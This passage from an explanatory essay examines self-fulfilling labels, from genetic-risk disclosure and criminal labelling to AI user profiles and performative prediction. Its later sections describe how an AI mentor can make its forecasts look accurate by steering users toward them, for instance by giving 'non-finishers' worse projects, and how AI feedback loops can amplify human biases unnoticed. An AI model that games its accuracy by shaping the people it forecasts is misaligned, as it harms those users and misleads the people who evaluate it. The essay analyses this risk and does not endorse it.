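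In the first experiment, 116 people did a demanding treadmill run, and the gene was CREB1, which earlier research had connected with exercise capacity. People who heard that they had the high-risk version gave up sooner than on their first run, took in less air at their peak, and exchanged oxygen and carbon dioxide less efficiently. In the second experiment, 107 people ate a meal, and the gene was FTO, which affects how full people feel after eating. Those who heard that they had the protected version felt fuller than after the same meal on the first visit, and the level of GLP-1 in their blood, a hormone that signals fullness, increased roughly two and a half times. The changes came mostly from bad news in the running experiment and from good news in the eating experiment.

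For some outcomes, what participants were told about their gene mattered more than which variant they actually had. This is less surprising given that a single common variant usually has a small effect. A researcher who studied only correctly informed patients could therefore overestimate the gene's effect by a factor of two or more.

The eating result is more convincing than the exercise result. A runner who believes their body is bad at exercise may choose to stop early, and their peak breathing measurements would then fall too, because they never reached their limit. People can't raise a gut hormone just to please an experimenter, though the hormone could still respond to expectation, much as a patient can improve after taking a sugar pill they believe is a drug.

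Both experiments measured what people did soon after hearing the result, in a task that reminded them of it. Trials that followed people for longer found much less effect. *Lifestyle Advice Combined with Personalized Estimates of Genetic or Phenotypic Risk* describes a trial of 569 healthy adults in England, some of whom received an estimate of their genetic risk of type 2 diabetes along with ordinary lifestyle advice. After eight weeks, their physical activity had changed by 0.85 kilojoules per kilogram per day more than that of people who got only the advice. The margin of error ran from −2.07 to 3.77, so the result was compatible with no effect. *Changes in Physical Activity Following a Genetic-Based Internet-Delivered Personalized Intervention* reports that telling participants which version of the FTO gene they had produced no observed effect on activity after six months.

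Averages like these can hide opposite reactions. The English trial combined people who learned that their risk was high with people who learned that it was low. A smaller trial of 100 young adults, *Impact of recognition of genetic information related to BMI* (2025), reported results for the high-risk people separately. They ate more fat and fast food, as though they could not control their weight, but they also exercised more. Because that trial gave people their true results, genes may explain some of the difference between its high-risk and low-risk groups.

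The long trials and the laboratory experiments also measured different things. A person may run badly on the day they hear bad news and still take just as many walks over the following months. But even a short-lived effect can mislead a mentor that tests a person soon after describing them. A tutor that says "you find algebra hard" just before an algebra quiz may lower the score it then uses to check that claim.

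### Labels that come from institutions

Sociologists described a more lasting kind of change. In *Social Pathology* (1951), Edwin Lemert distinguished *primary deviation*, rule-breaking that can have many causes, from *secondary deviation*, which grows out of how others react to the first act. A teenager who steals once and becomes known as a thief may lose his law-abiding friends and any chance of a job in a shop. He may then steal again, partly because of those losses, and come to see himself as a thief. Howard Becker added in *Outsiders* (1963) that whether an act counts as deviant depends on who makes the rules and whom they enforce them against, so two teenagers can do the same thing and only the one the police arrest is labelled a delinquent.

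*Labelling theory* predicts that punishing people for something can make them do it more. Kraut complained that much of the early research had no comparison group, and he cited studies of shoplifters that suggested the opposite. When a store caught people and treated them as thieves without sending them to jail, many seemed to stop stealing. Being labelled can also frighten people into behaving better, because it reminds them that others are watching and that a second offence will be punished more harshly.

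In Florida, a judge who sentences a guilty defendant to probation can withhold the formal finding of guilt. The defendant then keeps their civil rights and can lawfully say they have never been convicted of a felony. In *The labeling of convicted felons and its consequences for recidivism*, Chiricos, Barrick and colleagues (2007) compared reconvictions over two years between defendants who received the formal finding and those who did not, 95,919 people in all. Those formally labeled felons were significantly more likely to reoffend. According to Florida State University's *When criminal label closes doors, felons more likely to re-offend*, the label seemed to harm women, white people and people who had reached 30 without a conviction the most, which Chiricos attributed to their having more to lose.

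The judges did not choose at random, however. Chiricos has also found that race and ethnicity help predict who gets the label, independently of the legally relevant facts, according to a Florida State University summary of his work. Researchers can adjust for race because it is in the records, but not for something the judge noticed and nobody wrote down.

Suppose that 1,000 defendants have identical records, but 500 have a steady job that the files don't mention. Of those with a job, 10% will reoffend, and of those without one, 30% will, whatever the judge decides. The judges hear about the jobs in court and withhold the label from 80% of the employed and 40% of the unemployed. Among the 600 people without the label, 100 reoffend, or 17%. Among the 400 with it, 100 reoffend, or 25%. The label appears to raise reoffending by half, although it has no effect. In this example, 60% of defendants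 avoid the label and 20% of all defendants reoffend. The real figures in Florida were about 60% and 19%, so this kind of selection could produce a sizeable gap even with totals like Florida's.

Mueller-Smith and Schnepel (2021) avoided this problem in *Diversion in the Criminal Justice System* by studying a similar practice in Harris County, Texas. The courts there twice made abrupt changes to how often they let first-time felony defendants avoid a conviction. People who came to court just before and just after each change were otherwise alike, so the judges' private impressions could not explain a difference between them. Avoiding a conviction cut reoffending roughly in half over ten years and raised employment by nearly 50%. This makes it much more plausible that at least part of the Florida difference came from the conviction itself.

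It is less clear that either result has much to do with what people think of themselves. A Florida defendant whose judge withholds the label was still told in court that they are guilty. The two groups differ mainly in what employers and officials can find out and what the law allows them to do. The large, lasting effects of a criminal record are therefore better evidence of what happens when third parties act on a label than of what happens when a person believes it. A chatbot's private remark that a user is unreliable has none of these legal consequences.

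### Expecting other people to know

In the 1980s, the American sociologist Bruce Link proposed *modified labelling theory*, which explains how a label can do harm even if nobody treats the labelled person badly. Everyone grows up learning common beliefs about psychiatric patients, for example that employers won't trust them. These beliefs don't matter much to most people, but someone who receives a psychiatric diagnosis has reason to think the beliefs now apply to them. They may expect rejection and protect themselves by keeping the diagnosis secret or avoiding people, and can lose friends and jobs as a result. Link argued that these losses can make the person's condition worse or bring it back, but he did not claim that the label caused the original illness.

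Link tested this in *Understanding Labeling Effects in the Area of Mental Disorders* (1987) by asking people how much they thought others devalue psychiatric patients. Those who expected more rejection were more demoralised and more likely to be out of work, but only if they had a psychiatric label themselves. General pessimism probably doesn't explain this association, because it should have produced the same pattern in people without a label. However, a person who has lost a job because of a diagnosis would also learn to expect rejection, so the expectation may be a result of unemployment rather than a cause.

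An earlier experiment avoids that difficulty. In *Mental Illness and the Impact of Believing Others Know About It*, Farina, Gliha and colleagues (1971) had psychiatric patients work on a task with another person. They led half of the patients to believe this person knew about their psychiatric history. Those patients found the task harder, did worse at it and felt less appreciated, and observers thought they seemed more tense. All of the patients already had the diagnosis, so the difference came from what they thought the other person knew.

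Suppose a service stores user models, and a user finds the line "deep-seated guilt" in their profile. Even if they don't believe it, they may wonder who else has read it and become more guarded. The mentor would then learn less about them, and might add to the profile that they are guarded.

### Why some people grow into a label and others resist it

A label can change behaviour by changing what people conclude from their own actions. People often work out what they are like as an observer would, by looking at what they have done and asking why. The psychologist Daryl Bem called this *self-perception*. In *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, Burger and Caldwell (2003) paid some people a dollar to sign a petition about homelessness. They saw themselves as less altruistic than unpaid signers did, and two days later fewer of them agreed to help with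 a food drive, because the dollar gave them another explanation for signing. Telling people they were helpful had the opposite effect.

An explanation of someone's behaviour can change how they see it even if the explanation is inaccurate. *Whatever people say I am, that's what I am* (Cornelissen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2007) reports four studies in which people were described as environmentally concerned after they had done something green for unrelated reasons. The label led them to reinterpret the act as a sign of concern for the environment. Similarly, the mentor's user may have dropped one project because a client cancelled it and another because a child fell ill. After hearing "you don't finish things", the user may remember both as failures of character.

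Labels can also change what a person is trying to achieve. In *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance*, Mueller and Dweck (1998) gave fifth graders some problems, told them either that they must be clever or that they must have worked hard, and then gave them a much harder set. Afterwards, the children who had been told they were clever enjoyed the work less than the others, gave up more readily and did worse on a final set as easy as the first. Mueller and Dweck argue that these children wanted to go on looking clever and took failure as proof that they weren't. The evidence is now weaker, because Li and Bates (2019) repeated the procedure with Chinese schoolchildren and found little or no effect. The result also seems to conflict with that of the 1975 study, in which second graders benefited from hearing that they were good at maths, although those children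 did not fail a difficult test straight after the praise.

Other people resist the description. In *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966), Jack Brehm argued that people who feel that someone is restricting their freedom become motivated to restore it, often by doing what that person seems to forbid. He called this motivation *reactance*. Telling a user "You won't finish this" can make them want to finish it. Flattery can also provoke reactance if it seems self-serving. Miller, Brickman and Bolen thought that describing the children as tidy worked partly because it hid the attempt to persuade them, which suggests that the effect would fade once the children noticed the attempt.

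People sometimes react against a label for reasons other than wanting to disprove it. In Claude Steele's *Name-Calling and Compliance* (1975), a stranger phoned women and said something unflattering about them. A second caller later asked them to help a food cooperative. Women who had heard that they took little interest in their community agreed more often than women who had heard nothing bad, as reactance would predict. Women who had heard that they were bad drivers also agreed more often. Helping a cooperative could not show that they drove well, so they were probably trying to feel like good people again.

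Kraut's "uncharitable" householders did not react like this, and if anything gave less. One likely reason is that they had just refused to give, so they had fresh evidence that the label was true, whereas Steele's women had done nothing to earn theirs. How sure people are of themselves also seems to matter. In *A Battle of Wills* (Swann and Ely, 1984), interviewers questioned women they wrongly expected to be introverted or extraverted. The women usually behaved in line with their own view of themselves. They behaved as the interviewer expected only when the interviewer was confident in that expectation and they were unsure of their own view.

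A user is therefore most likely to come to fit a label when it explains something they have just done, they have no firm view of their own, and the source seems certain. A beginner who has just dropped their first two programming projects meets all three conditions when a confident mentor tells them they lack persistence. Someone who has finished ten novels will probably dismiss the same label, or be annoyed enough to start another novel.

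### When the label is correct

Correct labels can have side effects too. In *Increased Absenteeism from Work after Detection and Labeling of Hypertensive Patients*, Haynes, Sackett and colleagues (1978) screened Canadian steelworkers for high blood pressure, which usually has no symptoms. Men who learned they had it then missed about five more days of work a year through illness. The increase was greatest among those who had not known before, which suggests that learning of the condition, rather than the condition itself, caused the extra absences. The increase was also greater among men who did not take their treatment as prescribed.

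The diagnosis was still worth having, since treating high blood pressure prevents strokes. A label like this helps because it leads to something that works. The steelworkers who most clearly lost out were those who started to think of themselves as ill but didn't benefit from the pills.

A correct diagnosis can also replace a worse description. A child who can't hear the teacher may be called "inattentive" for years before anyone tests her hearing. The new label explains the same behaviour but leads to a hearing aid and a seat at the front instead of another telling-off. Psychiatric diagnoses often have more mixed effects. In *How does psychiatric diagnosis affect young people's self-concept and social identity?*, O'Connor, Kadianaki and colleagues (2018) reviewed interview studies and found that some young people felt relieved to have an explanation, while others felt devalued by the diagnosis.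 The same person could have both reactions.

A mentor can usually describe the same events in more than one way. After seeing two long projects abandoned, it could tell the user "you don't finish long projects" or "both projects stopped when the instructions became vague". The second description is easier to check and gives the user something to try, such as asking for clearer instructions. If the user does so and finishes the next project, the description was useful, though the mentor still won't know whether vague instructions stopped the first two.

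## Have machine inferences been shown to change the people they describe?

Software can now describe a person much as a teacher or a court does. For its description to fulfil itself, the software must infer something about the person and either tell them or treat them accordingly. The person must then change as a result, and later data about them must fit the inference better than they otherwise would have. Researchers have mostly tested one or two of these four steps at a time, and some of the clearest changes came from experiments in which the software had no description of the person.

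### Ratings and advertisements

The film website MovieLens predicts how many stars a user will give a film. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Dan Cosley and colleagues asked users to re-rate films. With no prediction shown, people mostly repeated their earlier rating. When the site showed a false prediction one star higher or lower, their new ratings tended to move towards it.

A prediction like this is a small claim about the user, and when the claim was false, users' ratings moved partway toward it. Recommenders also learn from the ratings they collect, and according to a University of Michigan lecture on the experiment, an interface that influences ratings also influences the recommender's measured error. But a new rating doesn't necessarily mean a new opinion, because someone who saw a film years ago may use the predicted rating as a reminder of what they thought. Users could also tell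 that something was wrong with the system when it manipulated its predictions.

Advertisements can describe a person more directly. In *An Audience of One* (2016), Christopher Summers, Robert Smith and Rebecca Walker Reczek showed people an advertisement and led some of them to believe that an advertiser had chosen it because of their online browsing. When the advertisement was for a sophisticated restaurant, those who believed this saw themselves as more sophisticated and were more interested in going. After seeing an advertisement for a green product that they believed was targeted in the same way, people saw themselves as more concerned about the environment. For the effect to occur, the label implied by the advertisement had to fit something they had done, which agrees with the experiments on labels from teachers and strangers.

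The people in the comparison groups saw the same advertisements, so their real browsing can't explain the difference. However, the researchers had invented the targeting, so the experiments show what can happen when people think a machine has described them, but not whether a real machine's inferences would have the same effect.

### Showing employees what an AI inferred from their messages

*Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and colleagues, 2026) used real inferences. ASPECT is a program that infers how someone communicates at work so that an AI agent can write in their style. Twenty employees of one large organisation exported 90 days of meeting transcripts, group chats and direct messages, and ran the program on their own laptops.

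ASPECT is built around a standard questionnaire, the Communication Styles Inventory. The study's version has 92 statements grouped into 23 facets, such as humour and conciseness. For each facet, OpenAI's o1 model searched batches of the person's messages for two to five moments that showed it. The model then used those moments to score each statement from 1 to 5 and gave a short reason. The participants answered the same questionnaire before they saw any of the model's scores.

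The program and the participant chose the same number 24% of the time, and the average gap was 1.39 points. Two people picking numbers from 1 to 5 at random would agree 20% of the time and differ by 1.6 points on average. ASPECT did better at identifying which statements suited a person more than others, with an average rank correlation of 0.39. A generic description of a polite office worker might also do fairly well on that measure, since most people think they are more logical than bad-tempered. Ranking the 20 people on a given facet was a harder test, and the correlations were often close to zero, although ASPECT did better on the broader dimension of expressiveness (0.48).

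Participants then compared the two sets of scores side by side, with large disagreements in red and quotations from their own messages as evidence. The researchers sorted 411 of these facet reviews by what the participant decided:

| Participant's decision | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's score | 141 |
| Kept their own score and rejected the AI's | 142 |
| Moved to a score in between | 42 |
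| Adopted the AI's score | 31 |
| Made no clear decision | 55 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives 99 instead of 42 for the reviews that ended in between. 42 is more likely to be right, because the five categories then add up to 411. Shang and colleagues call the counts approximate and estimate that 5 to 10 cases in each category could be borderline or mislabelled, but that is too few to explain a difference of 57. If 42 is right, participants moved towards the AI in 73 reviews, which is 18% of all reviews and 34% of the 215 in which they disagreed with the AI and reached a decision.

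Some of these participants seem to have learned something about themselves. One had said they didn't often make people laugh, then saw examples of themselves doing it. Another decided they had underestimated how much they talk. Others changed how they understood the question. One participant took "ingratiation" to mean sycophancy and gave themselves a 1, while the AI gave them a 4. After seeing that ordinary compliments counted, they settled on 2 or 3. They could have made that change without seeing their own behaviour differently.

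Other revisions are harder to interpret. ASPECT's scores for preciseness, which includes being structured and concise, were on average 1.69 points higher than the scores people gave themselves. Shang and colleagues think this happened partly because people edit their work messages, which makes almost anyone look organised. Yet after reading examples of their structured communication, one participant said "maybe I'm just a little harsh on myself", and another wanted to raise their own score. The two may have first rated themselves too modestly, or they may have accepted a bias that the program applied to nearly everybody.

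The quotations were genuine, but they can't settle this. ASPECT searched only for moments that showed a facet, not ones that contradicted it, which is like asking a stranger only the questions that suit an extravert. Ninety days of messages probably contain a few examples of almost any trait. Shang and colleagues suggest that future systems also retrieve counter-evidence.

More fundamentally, nobody in the study saw a false profile, whereas some participants in the genetic-risk experiments received a false result. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether ASPECT's 73 revisions were discoveries, suggestions or a mixture. The fact that people accept a claim is, alone, weak evidence that it's true. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment with undergraduates in which AI assistants were at first more persuasive when arguing for true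 claims, but by the final trials were equally persuasive when arguing for false ones. People may be harder to mislead about themselves, since they have much more evidence.

ASPECT's participants rejected the AI's score about twice as often as they moved towards it. One said that directing conversations was part of their job. Another had hosted meetings in which the program attributed other people's comments to the host. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) describes similar resistance among people who read an AI's more positive version of their own situation. They rated the new text 1.29 points lower on a five-point scale for how well it matched their current self, and they toned down language that was too assertive or cheerful.

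The ASPECT study consisted of a single two-hour session, so it covers only inference, disclosure and an immediate change in self-description. Someone who raised their humour score might have lowered it again the next morning, and the study did not measure whether anyone later behaved differently.

ASPECT's profile could also come to match a person's messages without changing the person. Shang and colleagues had an AI write replies to ten imaginary workplace situations, and participants ranked the replies without knowing how the AI had produced them. Replies based on ASPECT's profile ranked first 42.5% of the time, compared with 32.5% for generic replies and 25% for replies based on the participant's own ratings. No one sent these replies. But if an assistant sent such messages in an employee's name, ASPECT would read them when it next profiled the employee, and they would support the profile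 they were based on.

### Treating people according to a profile for five days

A Google DeepMind trial tested what happens when a chatbot uses a profile without drawing attention to it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots, and 992 completed the study. On each of five days, participants spent 15 to 20 minutes asking for relationship advice on topics such as setting boundaries, dealing with an old hurt and planning a difficult conversation.

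One chatbot had no personal information. Another received a summary of the person's earlier sessions, which the researchers updated after each day. The third received a "persona" that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a long intake survey about the person's personality, values, work and recent life. The persona replaced numbers with phrases, so a 4 out of 5 for focus became "often stays on task". The researchers told the two personalised chatbots to let this information shape their advice, preferably without stating it. Participants still rated these chatbots as more personalised than the first, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations.

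Personalisation had few other effects. People who used the personalised chatbots did not feel closer to them, find them more competent or regret sharing information more. They also did not accept more impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance on AI. Closeness and perceived usefulness rose over the five days, but by about as much with the chatbot that had no personal information. Akbulut and colleagues cite an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues (2025) in which a chatbot's memory of past chats also had no effect on people's social or emotional health.

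The outcome closest to how people see themselves was *self-efficacy*, or confidence in their ability to cope. Participants rated statements such as "I am able to solve most problems on my own" before and after the trial. Neither form of personalisation had a detectable effect, and the estimates suggest that any average change was unlikely to exceed about 0.13 points on the five-point scale.

That average could still hide people becoming more like their profiles. Suppose half of the profiles describe confident people and half describe people who doubt themselves, and that being treated accordingly moves everyone 0.2 points towards their description. The confident people rise by 0.2, the doubters fall by 0.2, and the average doesn't change. Let $T=1$ if a chatbot uses a person's profile and 0 if it does not, and let $P$ be $+1$ for a confident profile and $-1$ for a doubtful one. A simple model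 of later self-efficacy is

$$Y = \alpha + \lambda P + \beta T + \delta TP + \text{error}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the difference that would exist anyway, $\beta$ is the average effect of personalisation, and $\delta$ is how far people move towards their own profiles. In the example, $\beta$ is 0 and $\delta$ is 0.2. The trial's comparisons between groups estimate $\beta$. The researchers did not measure whether people moved towards their stored profiles, and they did not repeat the intake survey's personality and values questions at the end. Repeating them would have shown whether the group with personas had moved towards those personas more than the other groups.

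After the first session, people in both personalised groups agreed less strongly than those with the ordinary chatbot that they would act on its advice, which counts against the idea that a chatbot with a profile has more influence. The difference was 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with a persona, on a seven-point scale. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this was reactance, because a chatbot that seems to know things about you so soon can feel presumptuous. But the memory chatbot had no memories to use on the first day, and differed from the ordinary chatbot only in being instructed to personalise its replies. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the instructions may explain the difference. The gap narrowed in later sessions, most clearly for the persona group.

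People whose chatbot had a persona also ended up more comfortable asking experts for advice than the group without personalisation. The number of personal details people revealed grew fastest with the memory chatbot. If that pattern is real, a chatbot that remembers people can lead them to supply more material for its next summary of them. Neither change means that people became more like their profiles.

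The trial also did not test some of the ways a mentor can affect someone. Every participant received the same five topics, so the chatbots could not withhold a difficult task from a person whose profile suggested they would fail, as a mentor does when it sets only short tasks. The profiles came from what people had said about themselves, and the researchers told the chatbots not to speculate further. The results therefore don't apply to a mentor that concludes from a few remarks that someone has "deep-seated guilt". Akbulut and colleagues call the effect of such inferences an important gap.

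### AI systems that change people without describing them

AI can also shift people's judgements of things other than themselves. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one, participants judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, with a slight tendency to say "sad". An AI trained on their answers said "sad" more often than they had, and new participants who saw the AI's answers became more likely to say "sad" themselves. People's biases grew more in such exchanges with AI than in exchanges with other people, and participants often didn't notice.

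This experiment covers more of the loop than the ASPECT study or the Google DeepMind trial. The AI learned something from people, acted on it, and moved people's answers closer to its own. But the answers were about strangers' faces, so the AI's judgement could become more common without any change in the strangers themselves.

*Unconscious Other's Impression Changer* (2022) reports that viewers formed better or worse impressions of other people when researchers deliberately biased an AI's estimates of those people's emotions. This effect matters most for people whom someone else is judging. If an AI tells a manager that an employee seems hostile, the manager might start to see hostility and become colder, and the employee might respond in kind. The study showed the change in the viewer's impression, and the telephone experiment with false photographs showed that a mistaken impression can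 change how the other person behaves. The two effects could plausibly combine, but neither experiment tested that.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, found a brief change in what people said mattered to them. They asked 200 American adults to write advice about three dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better-paid job in another city when their partner wants to stay. After each one, participants completed a questionnaire about their own values. The score compared *personal focus*, such as achievement and independence, with *social focus*, such as tradition and care for others.

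For the second dilemma, three groups first discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. A fourth group read a fixed text that the researchers had assembled from the same three models' responses. The effect is how much more the people who chatted changed than the people who only read:

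$$\tau = (C_2 - C_1) - (R_2 - R_1)$$

$C$ is the average score of the group that chatted, $R$ is the average score of the group that read, and the numbers indicate the phases of the study.

All three chatbots shifted people towards personal focus, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the shift came from people giving more weight to success and status. The differences from the reading group were close to zero by the end of the third dilemma, which took only about six minutes and which nobody discussed with an AI.

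The chatbots had no profiles of the participants, so the shift wasn't a case of people coming to match a description. The chatbots' side of the conversation may not have caused it either, because people who chatted spent a median of almost four minutes longer on the second dilemma and may have just thought about it more. But the timing points to a risk for any service that builds profiles. If a mentor discusses a user's career and then asks about their values, it may record a priority that the discussion created and that would have faded within hours. Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring values before the conversation, separately from it, or again after a delay.

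Rahman and colleagues describe a longer-lasting effect, from an experiment in which five-minute chats with a chatbot that was trying to change people's moral judgements had effects that lasted two weeks. They also cite work in which people's confidence moved towards an AI adviser's and stayed there when they later made decisions alone. In other work they cite, people's ratings of their own personality moved towards a chatbot's traits. In both cases people became more like the AI, which isn't usually the same as becoming more like what the AI infers about them. The two could coincide if a mentor imitates its user. For example, a chatbot that infers someone is hesitant, and talks hesitantly to match, might make them more hesitant.

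### The step nobody has tested

There is some evidence for each of the first three steps. AI can extract a rough and biased profile from someone's messages. People sometimes revise what they say about themselves after seeing such a profile, or merely because they think a machine has labelled them. Conversations with AI can also change people's judgements and priorities. There is weaker evidence that an AI's own false inference can change how someone behaves. Neither Shang and colleagues nor Akbulut and colleagues gave people randomly chosen true and false descriptions, so neither study could show this.

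Together, these results don't prove the full loop. In the ASPECT study, people revised their scores after reading quotations from their own messages, but a chatbot that uses a profile without mentioning it doesn't show them such quotations. The shift in values lasted minutes. For a profile written months ago to change someone, the effect would have to last longer or the mentor would have to keep renewing it, which a mentor in daily use could do. Akbulut and colleagues came closest to testing the full loop, but their trial lasted five days and they did not measure whether people had become more like their profiles by the end.

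## Why can a model that changes people still look accurate?

When a mentor influences what its users do, the record can be exactly the same whether its model described a real difference between them or created that difference.

### Two mentors, one record

In a made-up example, a mentor has 1,000 users, each about to start a project. It labels 500 of them "finishers" and predicts that each has an 80% chance of finishing. It labels the other 500 "non-finishers" and predicts a 30% chance for each.

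In case A, the mentor assigns the labels arbitrarily. Every user would have a 60% chance of finishing if the mentor treated them all the same. Instead, it gives the "finishers" well-planned projects and detailed feedback, which raises their chance to 80%. It gives the "non-finishers" vague projects and little feedback, which lowers theirs to 30%.

In case B, the labels reflect a real difference between users. Half of them have an 80% chance of finishing and the other half have a 30% chance. The mentor can tell which users are in which half, and nothing it does changes their chances.

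| Label | Forecast | Users | Expected to finish in case A | Expected to finish in case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finisher | 80% | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Non-finisher | 30% | 500 | 150 | 150 |

The forecasts are perfectly calibrated in both cases, since 80% of the first group and 30% of the second group finish. The expected Brier score is 0.16 for the "finishers" and 0.21 for the "non-finishers", which averages 0.185. Forecasting the overall finishing rate of 55% for everybody would score 0.2475. Across all pairs of one user who finished and one who didn't, the user who finished has the higher forecast in 57% and the same forecast in 37%. Counting ties as half, discrimination (AUC) is about 0.75.

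A better measure of accuracy wouldn't show whether the model changed people, because every such measure uses the same forecasts and outcomes. Data from a million users wouldn't show it either. Mixed cases can also produce the same record, such as when the mentor's handling widens a real gap of 20 points to 50. A clinic that tells every patient their true genetic result has the same problem.

If the mentor treated a "non-finisher" like a "finisher", the user's chance of finishing would rise to 80% in case A but stay at 30% in case B. No "non-finisher" in the record was treated that way, so telling the cases apart requires an experiment in which the mentor sometimes treats people contrary to their labels. The record also doesn't show that 600 users in case A would have finished if the mentor had treated them all alike, rather than the 550 who did.

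### Learning and steering

Machine learning normally assumes that a model's forecasts don't affect the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) replaced this assumption with a *distribution map*, written $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for a model's settings and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the pattern of people and outcomes that results when somebody uses that model. In case B, the pattern is the same whatever model the mentor uses. In case A, it depends on whether the mentor labels people.

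Write $\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\varphi))$ for the average error of model $\theta$ on the data that arise while model $\varphi$ is in use. The *performative risk* of a model is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta))$$

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, split this quantity in two:

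$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\varphi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\varphi))}_{\text{steering}}$$

The first term is the error the new model would make on people as they are now, under the old model $\varphi$. The rest is how much that error changes because the new model changes the people. A forecaster can therefore score well by learning what people are like or by making them easier to forecast.

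For the two cases above, let $\varphi$ be a mentor that treats everyone alike. In case B, the learning term is 0.185 and the steering term is zero. In case A, the forecasts of 80% and 30% would have scored 0.305 on users who all have a 60% chance, which is worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time. Steering then lowers the total to 0.185, a reduction of 0.12, so the mentor in case A looks as accurate as the one in case B despite forecasting badly.

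The formula alone doesn't determine which case applies. Calculating the steering term requires knowing what happens under $\varphi$, and a mentor that has labelled everybody has no data on that.

### Can a public forecast come true at all?

Economists first worried about the opposite problem, that forecasts would make themselves wrong. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible because people would react to any forecast with enough authority and change the outcome. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, showed that a forecast can be accurate even when people react to it.

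Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished *private* predictions, which nobody reacts to, from *public* ones, which can alter events. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present their argument, and Simon's, with a response function $R$. If the forecaster announces $\hat{y}$, the outcome is $R(\hat{y})$, and both numbers lie between 0 and 1. A public forecast comes true if

$$\hat{y} = R(\hat{y})$$

Suppose people who hear a gloomy forecast work harder, so that when the mentor forecasts that a share $\hat{y}$ of its users will finish, the share who do is $R(\hat{y}) = 0.9 - 0.5\hat{y}$. If the mentor announces 20%, 80% finish, and if it announces 80%, only 50% finish. But if it announces 60%, the forecast is correct. A forecast that matches its outcome always exists if $R$ is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. On a graph, $R$ starts at or above the diagonal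 line where forecast and outcome are equal and ends at or below it, so it must touch the line somewhere.

In practice, a small change in a forecast can cause a large change in how people respond to it. Perdomo (2025) notes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed cut-off. In an extreme version, any single forecast is wrong, because everyone with a forecast below 50% gets help and succeeds, while everyone else gets none and fails.

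Several different forecasts of the same event can also be correct. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a bank run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Given the response curve in the example, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be correct if published. The 90% forecast could therefore be accurate and still be weak evidence of the bank's condition the day before.

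### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues defined two ways for a model to be the best available. A model is *performatively stable* if no rival beats it on the data that its own use produces:

$$\theta_{\text{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{PS}}))$$

It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when each candidate is judged on the data that its own use would produce:

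$$\theta_{\text{PO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta))$$

The mentor in case A is stable. Anyone who analyses its record will find that the best forecasts are 80% for a "finisher" and 30% for a "non-finisher", which are the forecasts it already makes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data gathered while a stable model is in use never give a reason to change it. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that stability is also much easier to check than optimality. Checking stability requires data from only the model in use, while confirming that a model is optimal requires knowing what would happen under every alternative.

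An optimal model has the lower error of the two, but this doesn't make it more honest. If a mentor forecasts a chance of $p$ and the true chance is $q$, its expected Brier score is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first part penalizes a mismatch. The second penalizes unpredictability, and is largest when $q$ is 0.5 and zero when $q$ is 0 or 1. Any mentor can reduce the first part by reporting the truth, but only a mentor with influence can reduce the second, by pushing $q$ towards 0 or 1.

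Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. To apply this to a mentor, suppose it can distinguish two equally large groups of users, who would have a 60% and a 40% chance of finishing if it forecast 50% for everyone. Each point by which a forecast departs from 50% moves the true chance a quarter of a point in the same direction. The stable forecasts are then about 63% and 37%, which match the true chances that result. The optimal forecasts are 70% and 30%, although the true chances are then 65% and 35%.

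The exaggerated forecasts score 0.230 and the honest ones 0.232, where lower is better. Errors in the exaggerated forecasts worsen their score a little, but the mentor's users have also become more predictable, which improves it by slightly more. The exaggeration leaves users who started with a 40% chance of finishing less likely to finish.

In this example the difference is tiny, as it generally is when influence is weak. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the error measure, the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to how strongly the model's settings affect the data. If a mentor's influence is as small as that of the average teacher in Jussim's summary, there is little to gain from exaggeration. There is more reason to worry when one mentor controls most of what a person gets to try.

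### Perfect calibration with no information

Perdomo's 2025 paper proved that a forecaster who influences people can always be calibrated, even though a gloomy forecast can provoke people into disproving it. The method treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Some algorithms stay calibrated on average even against this opponent, and a forecaster can pick at random among the rules such an algorithm used over many rounds. The remaining error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations. Unlike the 1954 results, this works even if a small change in the forecast causes a sudden jump in people's responses.

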